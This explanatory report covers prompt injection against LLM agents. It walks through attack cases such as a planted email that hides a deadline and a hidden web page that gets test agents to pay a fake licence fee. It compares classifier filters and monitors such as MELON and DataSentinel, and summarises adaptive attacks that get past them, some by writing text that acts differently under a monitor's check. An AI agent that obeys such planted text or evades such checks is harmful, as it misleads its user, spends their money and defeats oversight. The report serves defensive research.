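# Defending LLM Agents against Prompt Injection with Classifier Filters and Mechanism Design

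## Prompt injection and the two kinds of defence

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker puts instructions in text that the model will read, and the model follows them instead of its user's instructions. The programmer Simon Willison named the attack in 2022 after SQL injection, an older attack on databases, as he explains in *Prompt injection* (2025), his collected posts on the subject.

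The attack matters most for agents, which are language models that can call tools to do things like send mail, edit files or make payments. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that a person can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement, but an agent with access to a bank account can turn the same error into an action that is hard to reverse.

### One run of an agent

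*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a scenario, built for a public attack contest, in which an assistant has access to a mailbox. The user asks the assistant to check for urgent mail. The program that runs the assistant adds this request to the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next words. The context already holds a system prompt, in which the developer describes the assistant's job and its tools. The model outputs a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and its parameters, to fetch the inbox. Ordinary software executes the call and appends the result, including the message bodies, to the context. The model then reads the whole context again and produces either another tool call or a final answer.

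*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks the same loop into six steps, two of them optional (looking up stored documents and reasoning before acting). The weak point is the step where the tool returns its result, because this puts outside text in the same context as the developer's and user's words.

In the contest scenario, the attacker sends the user a marketing email containing an instruction to mark another message, about an important deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary. The attacker needs no other access to the system. If the model follows the instruction, its next tool call marks the message as read. The software executes the call because it is well-formed and comes from the agent, and the user gets a summary that omits the deadline.

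### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Programs use a language called SQL to query databases. A carelessly written website builds its query by pasting whatever a visitor typed into an SQL command, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can change the command. A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it, and sends the visitor's text separately as the value for the blank. The database fixes the command's structure before the value arrives, so it treats the visitor's text only as a value, whatever the text contains.

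Language models have no equivalent of the blank that an SQL query can leave for data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that a database handles instructions and data by different processes, while a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens so far. Developers can put markers around untrusted text, but the markers are tokens too, and Willison showed in 2023 that an attacker could defeat them without even imitating them. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

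*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measures how models internally represent the source of text. Developers tag each part of the context with its source, such as system, user or tool. The researchers wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to text that sounded like a user but was tagged as tool output. In one model, the classifier read this text as 88% "user" and 9% "tool". Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

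Models do not obey every instruction they read. In a separate test by Ye and colleagues, most models followed a plain injection in 0 to 2% of runs, though one small open model did so in 26%. They argue that models often refuse because they recognise a familiar attack from training, not because they have identified where the text came from. If they are right, models will refuse less reliably when an attack looks new.

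Another difficulty, which better tagging would not remove, is that users often want an agent to act on what it reads. In one task from AgentDojo, a benchmark described below, the agent must pay a bill stored in a file, and it can learn the amount and the recipient only from that file. Wang and colleagues call such tasks context-dependent. A rule that retrieved text must never influence an action would stop the attacks, but it would also stop the agent from paying the bill.

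### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct injection, the attacker types instructions into the system to override the developer's. In indirect injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads while working. David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate who never uses the tool hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. Most of the research on agents concerns the indirect form, because people use agents to read strangers' emails and web pages.

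Jailbreaking, unlike prompt injection, is an attempt to get past the model's own safety training, typically by a user who wants an answer the model was taught to refuse. Willison calls an attack prompt injection only if somebody has joined trusted and untrusted text in one prompt. Ye and colleagues, however, count a jailbreak as an injection if the user's message imitates a source with more authority. The distinction still matters to anyone buying a detector. An email that asks an assistant to forward the latest sales figures to an outside address contains nothing offensive or forbidden, so a detector trained on jailbreaks may well miss it.

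### A payment scam aimed at agents

A case from mid-2026 shows how simple indirect injection can be and how easily people overstate it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a report by the security company Zscaler's research team, describes a website that posed as documentation for a Python library. The attacker had pushed it up the search results for programmers with installation problems. In text hidden from human visitors, the attacker told AI agents that buying a developer licence for three US dollars would fix the error. Agents could pay by card or cryptocurrency transfer. The same attacker had ten code repositories that linked to similar sites.

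Zscaler tested the trick by building an agent with a browser, a payment tool and no spending limit, and running it on 26 models in an isolated environment with no real money. Four of the models paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

The websites were real, but Zscaler's report does not show that an agent outside the laboratory ever paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, though in larger sums than the page requested. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments*, states that financial losses occurred, which Zscaler's evidence does not support.

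In SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, Amit Banker, a director of security research at the company, suspects that the attacker kept the price low to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' usual spending limits. Banker recommends two different kinds of defence: requiring human approval for every payment, and cleaning web content before it enters the document stores that models draw on.

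### Recognising bad text, or changing what an attack can gain

One kind of defence tries to recognise the planted text. A classifier filter is a model or rule set that labels text as malicious or harmless from its content and blocks what it labels malicious. To stop the scam, it would have to detect something wrong with the page. The other kind leaves the text unfiltered and changes the rules around the agent so that an attack gains less. If every payment needs the user's approval, the wording of the page matters much less, though a user who approves without looking loses this protection. A spending cap is weaker against this scam, because a three-dollar charge fits under most caps.

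Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, calls classifiers probabilistic controls and limits on tools deterministic ones. A probabilistic control makes an attack less likely to succeed, while a deterministic one gives the same verdict on the same action every time, however persuasive the text behind it. Developers also train models to give retrieved text less authority, which is another probabilistic control. David C is wary of blocking known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly, and wants designers to focus on constraining actions. The Frontier Model Forum agrees that detection should not stand alone, but doubts that an agent restricted by deterministic controls alone would be useful enough. They disagree mostly about how much usefulness those controls sacrifice, which is hard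 to settle because it depends on what people want the agent to do.

The second approach is called mechanism design, a term from economics that strictly fits only part of it. In the strict sense, mechanism design means using payoffs and penalties to set the rules of an interaction so that self-interested parties act as the designer wants. One such tool is a bond, which is money that a participant forfeits if found to have cheated. Rules are incentive compatible when honest behaviour is each party's best course under them. In a looser sense, the term also covers plain limits on what an agent may do, such as an action gate, a check outside the model that allows or refuses each tool call under a fixed policy. A gate imposes no penalty, but it belongs with these tools because it also changes what an attacker can get. Penalties require someone to collect from, and whoever hides an instruction on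 a web page has usually posted no bond and given no name.

### Terms for tests and for games

A *static test* evaluates a defence against attacks fixed before the defence was built. For example, a developer might run a new filter on 500 injection texts collected the year before. An *adaptive attacker* knows or probes the defence and changes the attack to get past it. For example, a sender whose message the filter blocks might reword it and try again.

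*Attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts, or of attack scenarios, in which the attacker reaches the goal, and the two measures can differ greatly. In the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but every model was successfully attacked at least once. If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability $p$, the probability of at least one success in $n$ attempts would be $1-(1-p)^n$, which is about 63% for $p = 0.005$ and $n = 200$. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough guide. The contest rates may also differ from those of real attacks. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which tool call they had to trigger, which real attackers seldom do, but most scenarios counted an attempt as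 a success only if the agent's final answer also hid the attack.

The remaining terms come from game theory. In a *leader-follower game*, also called a Stackelberg game, one side commits first and the other sees that commitment before responding. A company that ships a filter anyone can download is the leader, and an attacker who tests messages on a private copy before sending one is the follower. A *best response* is the action that gives a party the highest payoff, given what the others do. If the filter scans emails but not calendar invitations, and both would otherwise work equally well for the attack, the attacker's best response is to use an invitation.

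An action is *dominated* if some alternative does at least as well whatever the other players do, and sometimes does better. It is strictly dominated if the alternative always does better. Suppose an agent can pay only recipients whom the user has listed, the attacker is not on the list, and planting a request for payment costs the attacker one dollar. The attacker loses a dollar by planting the request, however the model interprets the text, and loses nothing by staying away, so planting is strictly dominated. A filter rarely has this effect, because it makes success less likely, and an attack with a small chance of a large gain can still be worthwhile.

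### What AgentDojo measures

Many published numbers on defences come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment with four simulated settings: an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has user tasks and injection tasks, which are attacker goals such as sending money to the attacker's account. AgentDojo pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting, which gives 40 × 6 cases in the workspace, 21 × 5 in Slack, 20 × 7 in travel and 16 × 9 in banking, for a total of 629. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the number of pairings at over 900.

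After each run, ordinary code determines the outcome by checking the state of the simulated accounts, such as whether the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use a language model as judge because an injection strong enough to hijack the agent might also hijack the judge. They report benign utility (the share of user tasks solved with no attack present), utility under attack (the share of cases in which the agent solves the user's task with no harmful side effects) and targeted attack success rate (here a share of cases, not of attempts).

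The attack success rate means little without the utility figures. A filter that blocked every tool result would stop every attack but leave the agent unable to do most of its work. Weak models can look safe for a similar reason. In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and Debenedetti and colleagues suspect that the weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's task even after the injection had worked.

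AgentDojo was meant to be a framework that researchers would extend with adaptive attacks, but it came with generic ones, and a study that runs only those is a static test. Wang and colleagues criticise injection benchmarks more generally because the user's request fully specifies most of the tasks, though AgentDojo's unpaid bill task is an exception. On such benchmarks, a defence that keeps retrieved text out of the agent's decisions therefore appears to reduce the agent's usefulness less than it would in an office where half the work is doing what emails ask.

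## How classifier filters work and what their errors cost

A classifier filter usually sits between a tool and the agent's context. It scores how closely the text the tool returns resembles an attack. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software around the agent blocks the document, cuts out the suspicious passage or stops the run. Filter designs differ mainly in how they compute the score.

### Pattern rules

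The simplest filters use regular expressions, search patterns that match a phrase and its close variants. The filter flags any text that contains a match. These filters run fast and need no training, but they catch only wording that someone anticipated.

In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested the pattern rules of their own open-source tool, prompt-shield, on 8,276 attack texts from three public collections. In this static test, the rules caught 63% of the texts. They caught about 92% of those that openly told the model to drop its earlier instructions, and about 99% of attempts to extract private data, which tend to contain giveaways such as an outside web address. When the planted instruction read like an ordinary request, the rules caught about 37% on average, since an email asking an assistant to book a room, for example, uses the same words whether a colleague or an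 attacker wrote it.

### Small trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples instead of matching text against a list of phrases, so it can catch rewordings that no pattern covers. Most developers start from DeBERTa, a small language model from Microsoft, and fine-tune it (train it further) on thousands of texts marked as harmless or malicious. The resulting classifier processes up to 512 tokens at a time and outputs a probability that the text is an attack.

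The security company Protect AI released a prompt-injection classifier in 2024. Its *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* reports a test on a fixed set of 20,000 prompts from collections not used in training. The classifier caught 99.74% of the attacks (its recall), and 91.59% of the texts it flagged were attacks (its precision). Combined with the reported accuracy of 95.25%, these figures imply that about half of the prompts were attacks and that the classifier wrongly flagged about 9% of the harmless ones.

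Meta released Prompt Guard 2 in April 2025 as part of a set of guardrails for agents (The Hacker News, *Meta Launches LlamaFirewall Framework*, 2025). The classifier flags only text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, according to Meta's model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*. The first version also had a label for text that might cause a model to follow unintended instructions, but Meta dropped it as too broad to be useful. The narrower definition leaves a gap, because a page like the licence scam that Zscaler found can work without mentioning earlier instructions.

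Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate in a static test on a private set of jailbreaks. Meta also tested it on AgentDojo, where it prevented 81.2% of attacks at a setting that reduced the agent's usefulness by 3%. Protect AI's classifier prevented 22.2% for the same reduction.

### A general model as the filter

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, July 2025) replaces the specialised classifier with an ordinary large language model. The software gives this model the tool's result and asks whether it contains an injected prompt. If the model finds one, it copies out the injected passage. Copies often differ from the original in spacing or punctuation, so the software searches the result for the same words in the same order, regardless of what comes between them, and deletes the match. The agent then continues with the cleaned result.

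Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor on AgentDojo with four fixed attacks, so their main result doesn't cover attacks that adapt to the filter. With GPT-4.1 as both agent and filter, PromptArmor missed 0.13% of contaminated tool results and wrongly flagged 0.56% of clean ones. The attack success rate, defined as the share of attack scenarios in which at least one of the four attacks worked, fell from 54.53% to zero. The agent also completed the user's task in more of the attacked cases (72%, up from 64%), because the filter deleted the injection and let the agent continue.

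GPT-4.1 could find nearly all of the attacks, even though it followed them in more than half of the scenarios when it had no filter. Spotting an instruction when asked to look for one is apparently much easier than ignoring it while doing something else. Another possible explanation is that the model had seen AgentDojo's published attacks during training. To test this, Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the start of each sample and asked it to continue. Its continuation closely matched the original in only 3.5% of cases, so memorisation is probably not the main reason for its high detection rate.

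### Tests hidden from the attacker

Two further designs let a model read the text, then check the model for signs that the text has taken control of it, rather than checking whether the text itself looks malicious.

*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, April 2025) uses a secret key, a random string of seven characters. The software tells a separate detection model to repeat the key while ignoring the text that follows, and then appends the document. If the key is missing from the output, an instruction in the document has probably diverted the model, and the filter flags the document. Earlier detectors used the same method with a standard model, but Liu and colleagues fine-tuned theirs to be easier to hijack, because a model that follows every planted instruction is a better detector.

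They set up the training as a game against a simulated attacker. Let $g$ be the detection model, $f$ the agent's model, $k$ the key and $s_d$ the instruction to repeat it. Let $x$ be a clean document, $x'$ a contaminated one, $s_t$ the user's instruction and $y$ the output the attacker wants. The loss $\ell$ is small when a model's output is close to the desired text, and $\|$ joins two texts. The objective, averaged over many tasks, is

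$$\min_g\Big[\max_{x'}\big(-\ell(k,\,g(s_d\|x'))-\alpha\,\ell(y,\,f(s_t\|x'))\big)+\beta\,\ell(k,\,g(s_d\|x))\Big]$$

In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for a document that leaves the key intact in the detector's output and still makes the agent's model do the attacker's task, so both losses inside the round brackets must be small. The outer minimisation adjusts the detector so that it loses the key on those documents, while the last term keeps it repeating the key on clean ones. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance these aims. Nobody can solve this exactly, so Liu and colleagues alternated for three rounds between improving the simulated attack and retraining the detector. This took about three hours on one graphics processor and cost 90 cents in rental.

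DataSentinel missed at most 7% of contaminated documents and raised almost no false alarms in a static test with nine existing attacks on seven text-processing tasks, such as spam detection and summarisation. When Shi and colleagues ran it on AgentDojo, which tests agents, it missed 48.78% of contaminated tool results, though its false positive rate was still only 0.10%. It may have missed more because Liu and colleagues had fine-tuned it on short news texts, which differ greatly from an inbox or a list of transactions.

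*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, February 2025) checks the tool calls an agent is about to make. At each step, the software runs the agent's model a second time on the same tool results, but replaces the user's request with a neutral task, such as summarising the content. If the user asked for a summary of the day's meetings and both runs try to send money to the same stranger, the instruction to send it must have come from the tool results. The software compares tool calls by meaning rather than exact wording, and stops the agent if a call in the real run is similar enough to any call the second run has made so far.

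On AgentDojo, a static test with four attacks, MELON cut the average attack success rate with GPT-4o from 16.06% of scenarios to 0.24%. It also reduced the share of user tasks the agent solved when there was no attack from 80% to 68%, and roughly doubles the cost of model calls. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that got past MELON on three models. In 73% of them, the attacker's goal needed no tool call, such as when the agent only had to recommend an expensive purchase in its answer.

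The paper's title calls MELON provable, but the proof covers a version with $n$ second runs, each with a different neutral task, while the experiments used only one. The proof bounds the chance of an error by $e^{-2n(\theta-\mu)^2}$, where $\theta$ is the threshold and $\mu$ the expected similarity between the calls in the original run and those in a second run. With $n=100$ and a gap of 0.2 between $\theta$ and $\mu$, the bound is about 0.03% (the paper prints 0.018%, apparently a slip). The bound requires the runs to err independently, but they all use the same model on the same documents, so an attack that escapes detection in one run will probably escape it in others.

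### Where to set the threshold

Lowering a filter's threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this tradeoff. One common measure is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. On English text, this was 98.7% for the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard and 99.8% for the second. But with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless texts, the first version caught 21.2% of attacks and the second caught 97.5%. The first version gave some harmless texts very high scores, so a threshold high enough to avoid flagging them also let most attacks through.

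The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If missing an attack causes a loss of $L$ and blocking a harmless document causes a loss of $c$, blocking makes sense whenever the probability of an attack exceeds $c/(L+c)$. For an agent that can make payments, $L$ might be a thousand times $c$, so the filter should block anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being an attack. That threshold would be far too low for an agent that only summarises news, because a missed attack would do much less harm.

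The value of $c$ depends on what the software does after an alarm. Zhu and colleagues tested a DeBERTa classifier that ended the run whenever it flagged something. With no attacks, the agent solved 38% of its tasks, down from 80% without the classifier. PromptArmor is less disruptive because it deletes the suspect text and lets the agent continue, but this may also make a wrong deletion harder to notice.

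False positive rates also depend on what counts as one input. Shi and colleagues found that Protect AI's classifier wrongly flagged 28% of clean tool results. If the errors were independent, an agent that reads three clean results in a task would have a 63% chance ($1-0.72^3$) of at least one false alarm. Zhu and colleagues counted whole tasks, and their DeBERTa classifier raised a false alarm in 62% of them.

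### Harmless text that looks like an attack

Many false alarms occur because injection texts in training data are full of words such as "ignore", so a classifier can score well by reacting to those words alone. Such a classifier will flag a programmer who asks whether it is safe to ignore a warning. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) call this over-defence and present a test for it, NotInject.

They first looked for words that were much more common in attack collections than in ordinary requests, and had a language model and three human reviewers weed out the irrelevant ones. They then had a model write 339 harmless sentences containing one, two or three of these trigger words, and checked the sentences by hand. NotInject contains no attacks, so a filter that never flagged anything would get a perfect score. The results mean something only beside the share of real attacks that the same filter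 catches, which Li and Liu measured on two other collections:

| Filter | NotInject texts passed | Attacks caught | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, first version | 0.9% | 97.1% | 15 ms |
| Deepset's classifier | 5.3% | 91.5% | 15 ms |
| Protect AI's classifier | 56.6% | 48.6% | 16 ms |
| Lakera Guard, a commercial service | 87.6% | 53.2% | 710 ms |
| Llama Guard 3, Meta's filter for harmful content | 99.7% | 28.3% | 787 ms |
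| GPT-4o, prompted as a detector | 86.7% | 79.1% | 7,907 ms |
| InjecGuard | 87.3% | 77.4% | 15 ms |

The first Prompt Guard caught almost every attack because it flagged almost everything containing a trigger word. Li and Liu built InjecGuard, which they later renamed PIGuard, to reduce such false alarms. After a first round of training, they gave the classifier every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single word is an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. They generated 1,000 harmless sentences from the flagged tokens, added these to the training data and retrained the classifier from scratch. The share of harmless NotInject texts that it passed rose from 64% to 87%, and detection of real attacks also improved slightly.

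Prompt Guard 2 appears to have fixed its predecessor's problem with false positives, but to miss many attacks as a result. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard* reports a false positive rate of 3.2% on NotInject. On Deepset's collection of injections, however, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.235. If it raised no false alarms there, that score means it caught about 13% of the attacks. Meta designed it to flag only explicit overrides, which would explain both results.

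Pattern rules, too, flag more harmless text when they are broadened to catch more attacks. Munirathinam added a detector that also matches synonyms of known attack phrases. It raised the F1 score on Deepset's collection from 0.033 to 0.378, but it also raised the number of NotInject sentences wrongly flagged from 3 to 13.

Prompted models have no numerical threshold to adjust, but they still differ widely in how they trade missed attacks against false alarms. In *CourtGuard*, Wu and Maslowski (2025) gave three small models the same detection prompt in a static test. Gemma 3 caught 96% of attack emails from a public contest and passed 58% of the harmless NotInject texts, while Phi 4 caught 17% and passed 99%. They then tried a mock trial, in which one copy of the model argues that the text is harmless, another argues that it is an attack, and a third decides. With Gemma, this raised the share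 of NotInject texts passed from 58% to 74% but cut the share of attacks caught from 96% to 74%.

A more capable model can reduce both error rates at once. Shi and colleagues ran PromptArmor with Qwen3 models of different sizes. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, wrongly flagged 63% of clean tool results. When they let it reason before answering, it missed 76% of contaminated results instead. For the model with 32 billion parameters, both error rates were close to zero.

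Training on the application's own material may also help. Meta recommends it, and *CAPTURE* (2025) trains separate classifiers for questions about Python, films and stocks, with harmless examples that use NotInject's trigger words in each setting. Neither approach settles what to do when the user wants the agent to follow instructions it finds. MELON raised false alarms on nine of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, and in all nine the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions stored elsewhere, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues reasonably argue that these tasks are real security risks rather than errors, but the user still doesn't get the task done.

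### When attacks are rare

Attacks are much rarer in an agent's ordinary reading than in test collections, which often contain about as many attacks as harmless texts, so a filter's alarms are more likely to be false in use. Suppose an agent reads a million documents, of which 100 contain an attack, and its filter catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents. The filter catches 99 attacks and raises 9,999 false alarms on the 999,900 harmless documents. Only about 1% of its 10,098 alarms are real.

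In general, if a share $p$ of documents contain attacks and the filter has recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{rp}{rp+f(1-p)}$$

When $p$ is tiny, precision depends almost entirely on $f$. For Protect AI's classifier, with a false positive rate of about 9%, precision would drop from 92% in its own test to about 0.1% here. PromptArmor's best false positive rate on AgentDojo was 0.07%, with GPT-4o as the filter, and even that would produce about seven false alarms for every real one. For half of the alarms to be real, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless document in 10,000. NotInject is far too small to confirm such a rate, since a filter could flag none of its 339 texts and still have a true false positive rate of nearly 1% on similar ones.

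The rate of 100 attacks per million is only an illustration. Liu and colleagues assume that most of the data an application reads is clean, but nobody has a reliable general figure. An agent that reads strangers' emails will encounter more attacks than one that reads a company's own files.

A filter whose alarms are 99% false can still be worth running. In the example, it blocks 101 harmless documents for each attack it stops, which is worthwhile if missing an attack does more than 101 times as much harm as blocking a harmless document. Human review is harder to justify because checking all 10,098 alarms at two minutes each would take about 337 hours, and a reviewer who sees a hundred false alarms for every real one may well start approving flagged documents without reading them.

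### The case for filters

Small classifiers cost very little to run. Groq, a hosting company, lists a price of four cents per million tokens on its product page for *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*. Scanning the million documents in the example would cost about 20 dollars if each were 500 tokens long. Meta measured 92 milliseconds per check on a data-centre processor, and 19 for a smaller version, so users would hardly notice the delay.

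A filter is also easy to install. It reads the text before the agent does, so the developer doesn't need to retrain the agent's model, remove any of its tools or have access to its internals. Shi and colleagues add that a filter built on a general model improves whenever someone releases a better general model.

Filters also stop many crude attacks. Copying a known phrase from the internet takes an attacker no effort, but even pattern rules catch most such copies, which leaves fewer attacks for the other defences to handle. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) presents its guardrails, which include Prompt Guard 2, as a final layer of defence because no deterministic solution to these risks exists.

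A filter can be useful without blocking anything. Microsoft's catalogue page for the first version, *Prompt Guard 86M*, suggests using the scores to decide which inputs people should investigate first. This suits the million-document example better than reviewing every alarm, because analysts can stop when they run out of time, and their labels can help train a later version. The first limitation Meta lists for Prompt Guard 2 is its vulnerability to attackers who write specifically to get past it.

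## What happens when the attacker adapts to the filter

Most of the detection rates in the previous section come from static tests, in which the attacker doesn't adapt to the filter. Protect AI's classifier, Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard are all free to download, so an attacker can test drafts of an injection on a private copy and send only one that passes.

In April 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues tailored attacks to eight defences and got past all of them, with attack success rates consistently above 50% (*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*). In October, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences in a larger study, *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of these defences had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The group later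 took the work to USENIX Security 2026.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Three of the twelve defences work through the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Three others train the model on examples of attacks. Four are filters: Protect AI's classifier, Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard and Model Armor, a commercial service from Google. The last two are DataSentinel and MELON, which rely on a test hidden from the attacker. Two of the twelve protect against jailbreaks, not prompt injection.

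Every attack in the study follows the same loop. The attacker proposes a text, sees how the defended system responds, scores the response and uses the best attempts so far to write the next one. The four kinds of attack differ in who or what does the proposing:

- Gradient attacks use the model's internal weights to calculate which changes to the text would help. Nasr and colleagues consider these unreliable on language models and tried them on only one defence, against jailbreaks.
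- Reinforcement learning trains an attacker model by rewarding it for attempts that score well. This model also received the methods section of the paper that described the defence.
- Search attacks use an ordinary language model, here Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rewrite the most promising earlier attempts. A second model grades each attempt from 1 to 10, so that a near miss counts for more than a complete failure.
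- Human attackers took part in an online contest with more than 500 participants and 20,000 dollars in prizes.

The search attack and the human contestants both tried to get past the filters. After each attempt, the search attack received the agent's output, whether the filter had raised an alarm, and the filter's confidence score. It ran on 80 cases from AgentDojo's workspace, Slack and travel settings, with up to 800 queries per case. The attack success rate here is the share of cases in which at least one attempt worked.

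### What the search attack did to the filters

These results use Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model. The static test used a single attack template from AgentDojo. The median covers only the cases that the search eventually broke.

| Defence | Static success rate | Adaptive success rate | Median queries to first success | User tasks solved with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
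| Prompt Guard 2 | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Protect AI's classifier | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

PIGuard and MELON would both have had perfect scores on a static test. Against the search attack, PIGuard stopped the attack in 29% of cases and MELON in 11%. PIGuard seems to be the better of the small classifiers, because Protect AI's classifier stopped fewer attacks and made the agent fail as many user tasks. But with PIGuard the agent completes 39% of its tasks instead of 74%, which is a large loss for that protection.

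Prompt Guard 2 barely reduced even the success rate of static attacks, although Meta had reported that it prevented 81% of attacks on AgentDojo. The two tests probably used different thresholds.

The static template failed in every case against GPT-5 Mini even without a filter, so that test could not show whether the filters helped. The search attack succeeded in 75% of cases both with no filter and with Prompt Guard 2, in 56% with Model Armor, and in 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise these rates, but did not test this.

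Many of the successful attack texts got past the filters because they looked like routine office notices. They contained no reference to earlier instructions and no obviously harmful request, and they presented the attacker's action as a normal step in the user's task. A filter that checks such a notice out of context can block it only by also blocking real notices of the same kind. Lowering the threshold would therefore help little, especially when attacks are rare and most alarms are already false.

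### Getting past the hidden tests

MELON runs the agent's model a second time with a neutral task and raises an alarm if both runs make the same tool call. The search attack succeeded in 76% of cases with Llama 3.3 70B without any description of MELON. It found texts by trial and error that produced the harmful call only in the real run. When Nasr and colleagues supplied full details of MELON, the search soon produced texts with instructions to act differently depending on the model's task, and the success rate rose to 95%. Such texts would probably get past extra neutral runs too, so MELON's proof, which assumes independent errors, is little help against them.

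Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to attack DataSentinel, the detector that must repeat a secret key, and they measured success differently. They took two of its original text-processing tasks, judging sentiment and recognising spam, and tried to make the system do one when the user had asked for the other. The system performed the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model would, and the detector missed every attack.

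Liu and colleagues trained DataSentinel against a simulated attacker for only three rounds. Nasr and colleagues then used an attacker model to keep attacking the finished detector. The model's early attempts failed almost completely, but partway through a few partly worked, and it quickly refined those. It had unusually good feedback, however, because its score included how likely the detector was to repeat the key. Few outsiders would have that information about a private system.

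### People against the search program

In the contest, participants attacked agents in 40 challenges built on AgentDojo. They could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls after each submission, but were not told which defence, if any, was in place. At least one participant succeeded in each challenge. Overall, participants produced 69 successful injections against MELON and 123 against the strictest filter setting.

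Participants together succeeded in all 29 scenarios that both they and the search program attempted, while the program succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the participants, because hundreds of them could try each scenario and the program had a single run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two had lower success rates than the program. Skilled people are still worth hiring to test a defence, but the gap between one good attacker and a program was already small in 2025.

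The contest also recorded success per submission, which gives a different view of MELON. On one task, it cut the rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning from 11.1% of submissions to 0.4%, which would matter against an attacker who gets only a few attempts. But with Prompt Guard 2, the rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. The filter itself seems unlikely to have helped attackers, so the rise may have come from participants reusing texts that had worked in the undefended version of the challenge.

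### How far the results go

Nasr and colleagues wanted to learn whether a defence can hold, not how hard it is to break, so they assumed an attacker with a large amount of computing power. In practice, the search attack needed fairly few queries. It usually stopped improving after 100 to 200, and the median successful attack on a filtered Gemini agent took fewer than 50. Their assumption about the feedback an attacker gets is more generous. A real attacker can get a confidence score from a filter that anyone can download, and can rent the same model that the agent uses, but usually can't see the victim's full setup (its prompt, tools and thresholds).

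The success rates also cannot be used to rank the twelve defences. Nasr and colleagues mostly followed each defence's original test, so the tasks, models and definitions of success vary. Even on AgentDojo, they left out some attacker goals for Protect AI's classifier because it blanked out the secret the attacker was trying to steal.

They also tested each defence on its own, while most developers who use a filter would combine it with other protections. They write that their attacks got past combinations of filters too, but they report rates only for one added defence at a time. Their closest test to a layered defence added a filter to Meta-SecAlign, a model its developers trained to resist injection. The search succeeded in 96% of cases with Meta-SecAlign alone, 84% with MELON added and 64% with PIGuard added. Adding a filter lowered the success rate, but not enough for an agent that handles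 money.

Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that filters are still useful against crude attacks. But their results undermine the claim that a defence with a near-zero attack success rate on a published benchmark will hold against someone trying to get past it.

### Attackers who see only success or failure

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, gave their attacker much less information. It doesn't know the user's request or which defence is running, though it knows the general types of defence from published research. Its only feedback is the number of cases in a set where an injection succeeded. This is roughly the position of a criminal who plants a fake payment request on a web page and counts the payments that arrive. In each of a small, fixed number of rounds, a language model uses the record of past attempts to propose why some worked better and write a new one.

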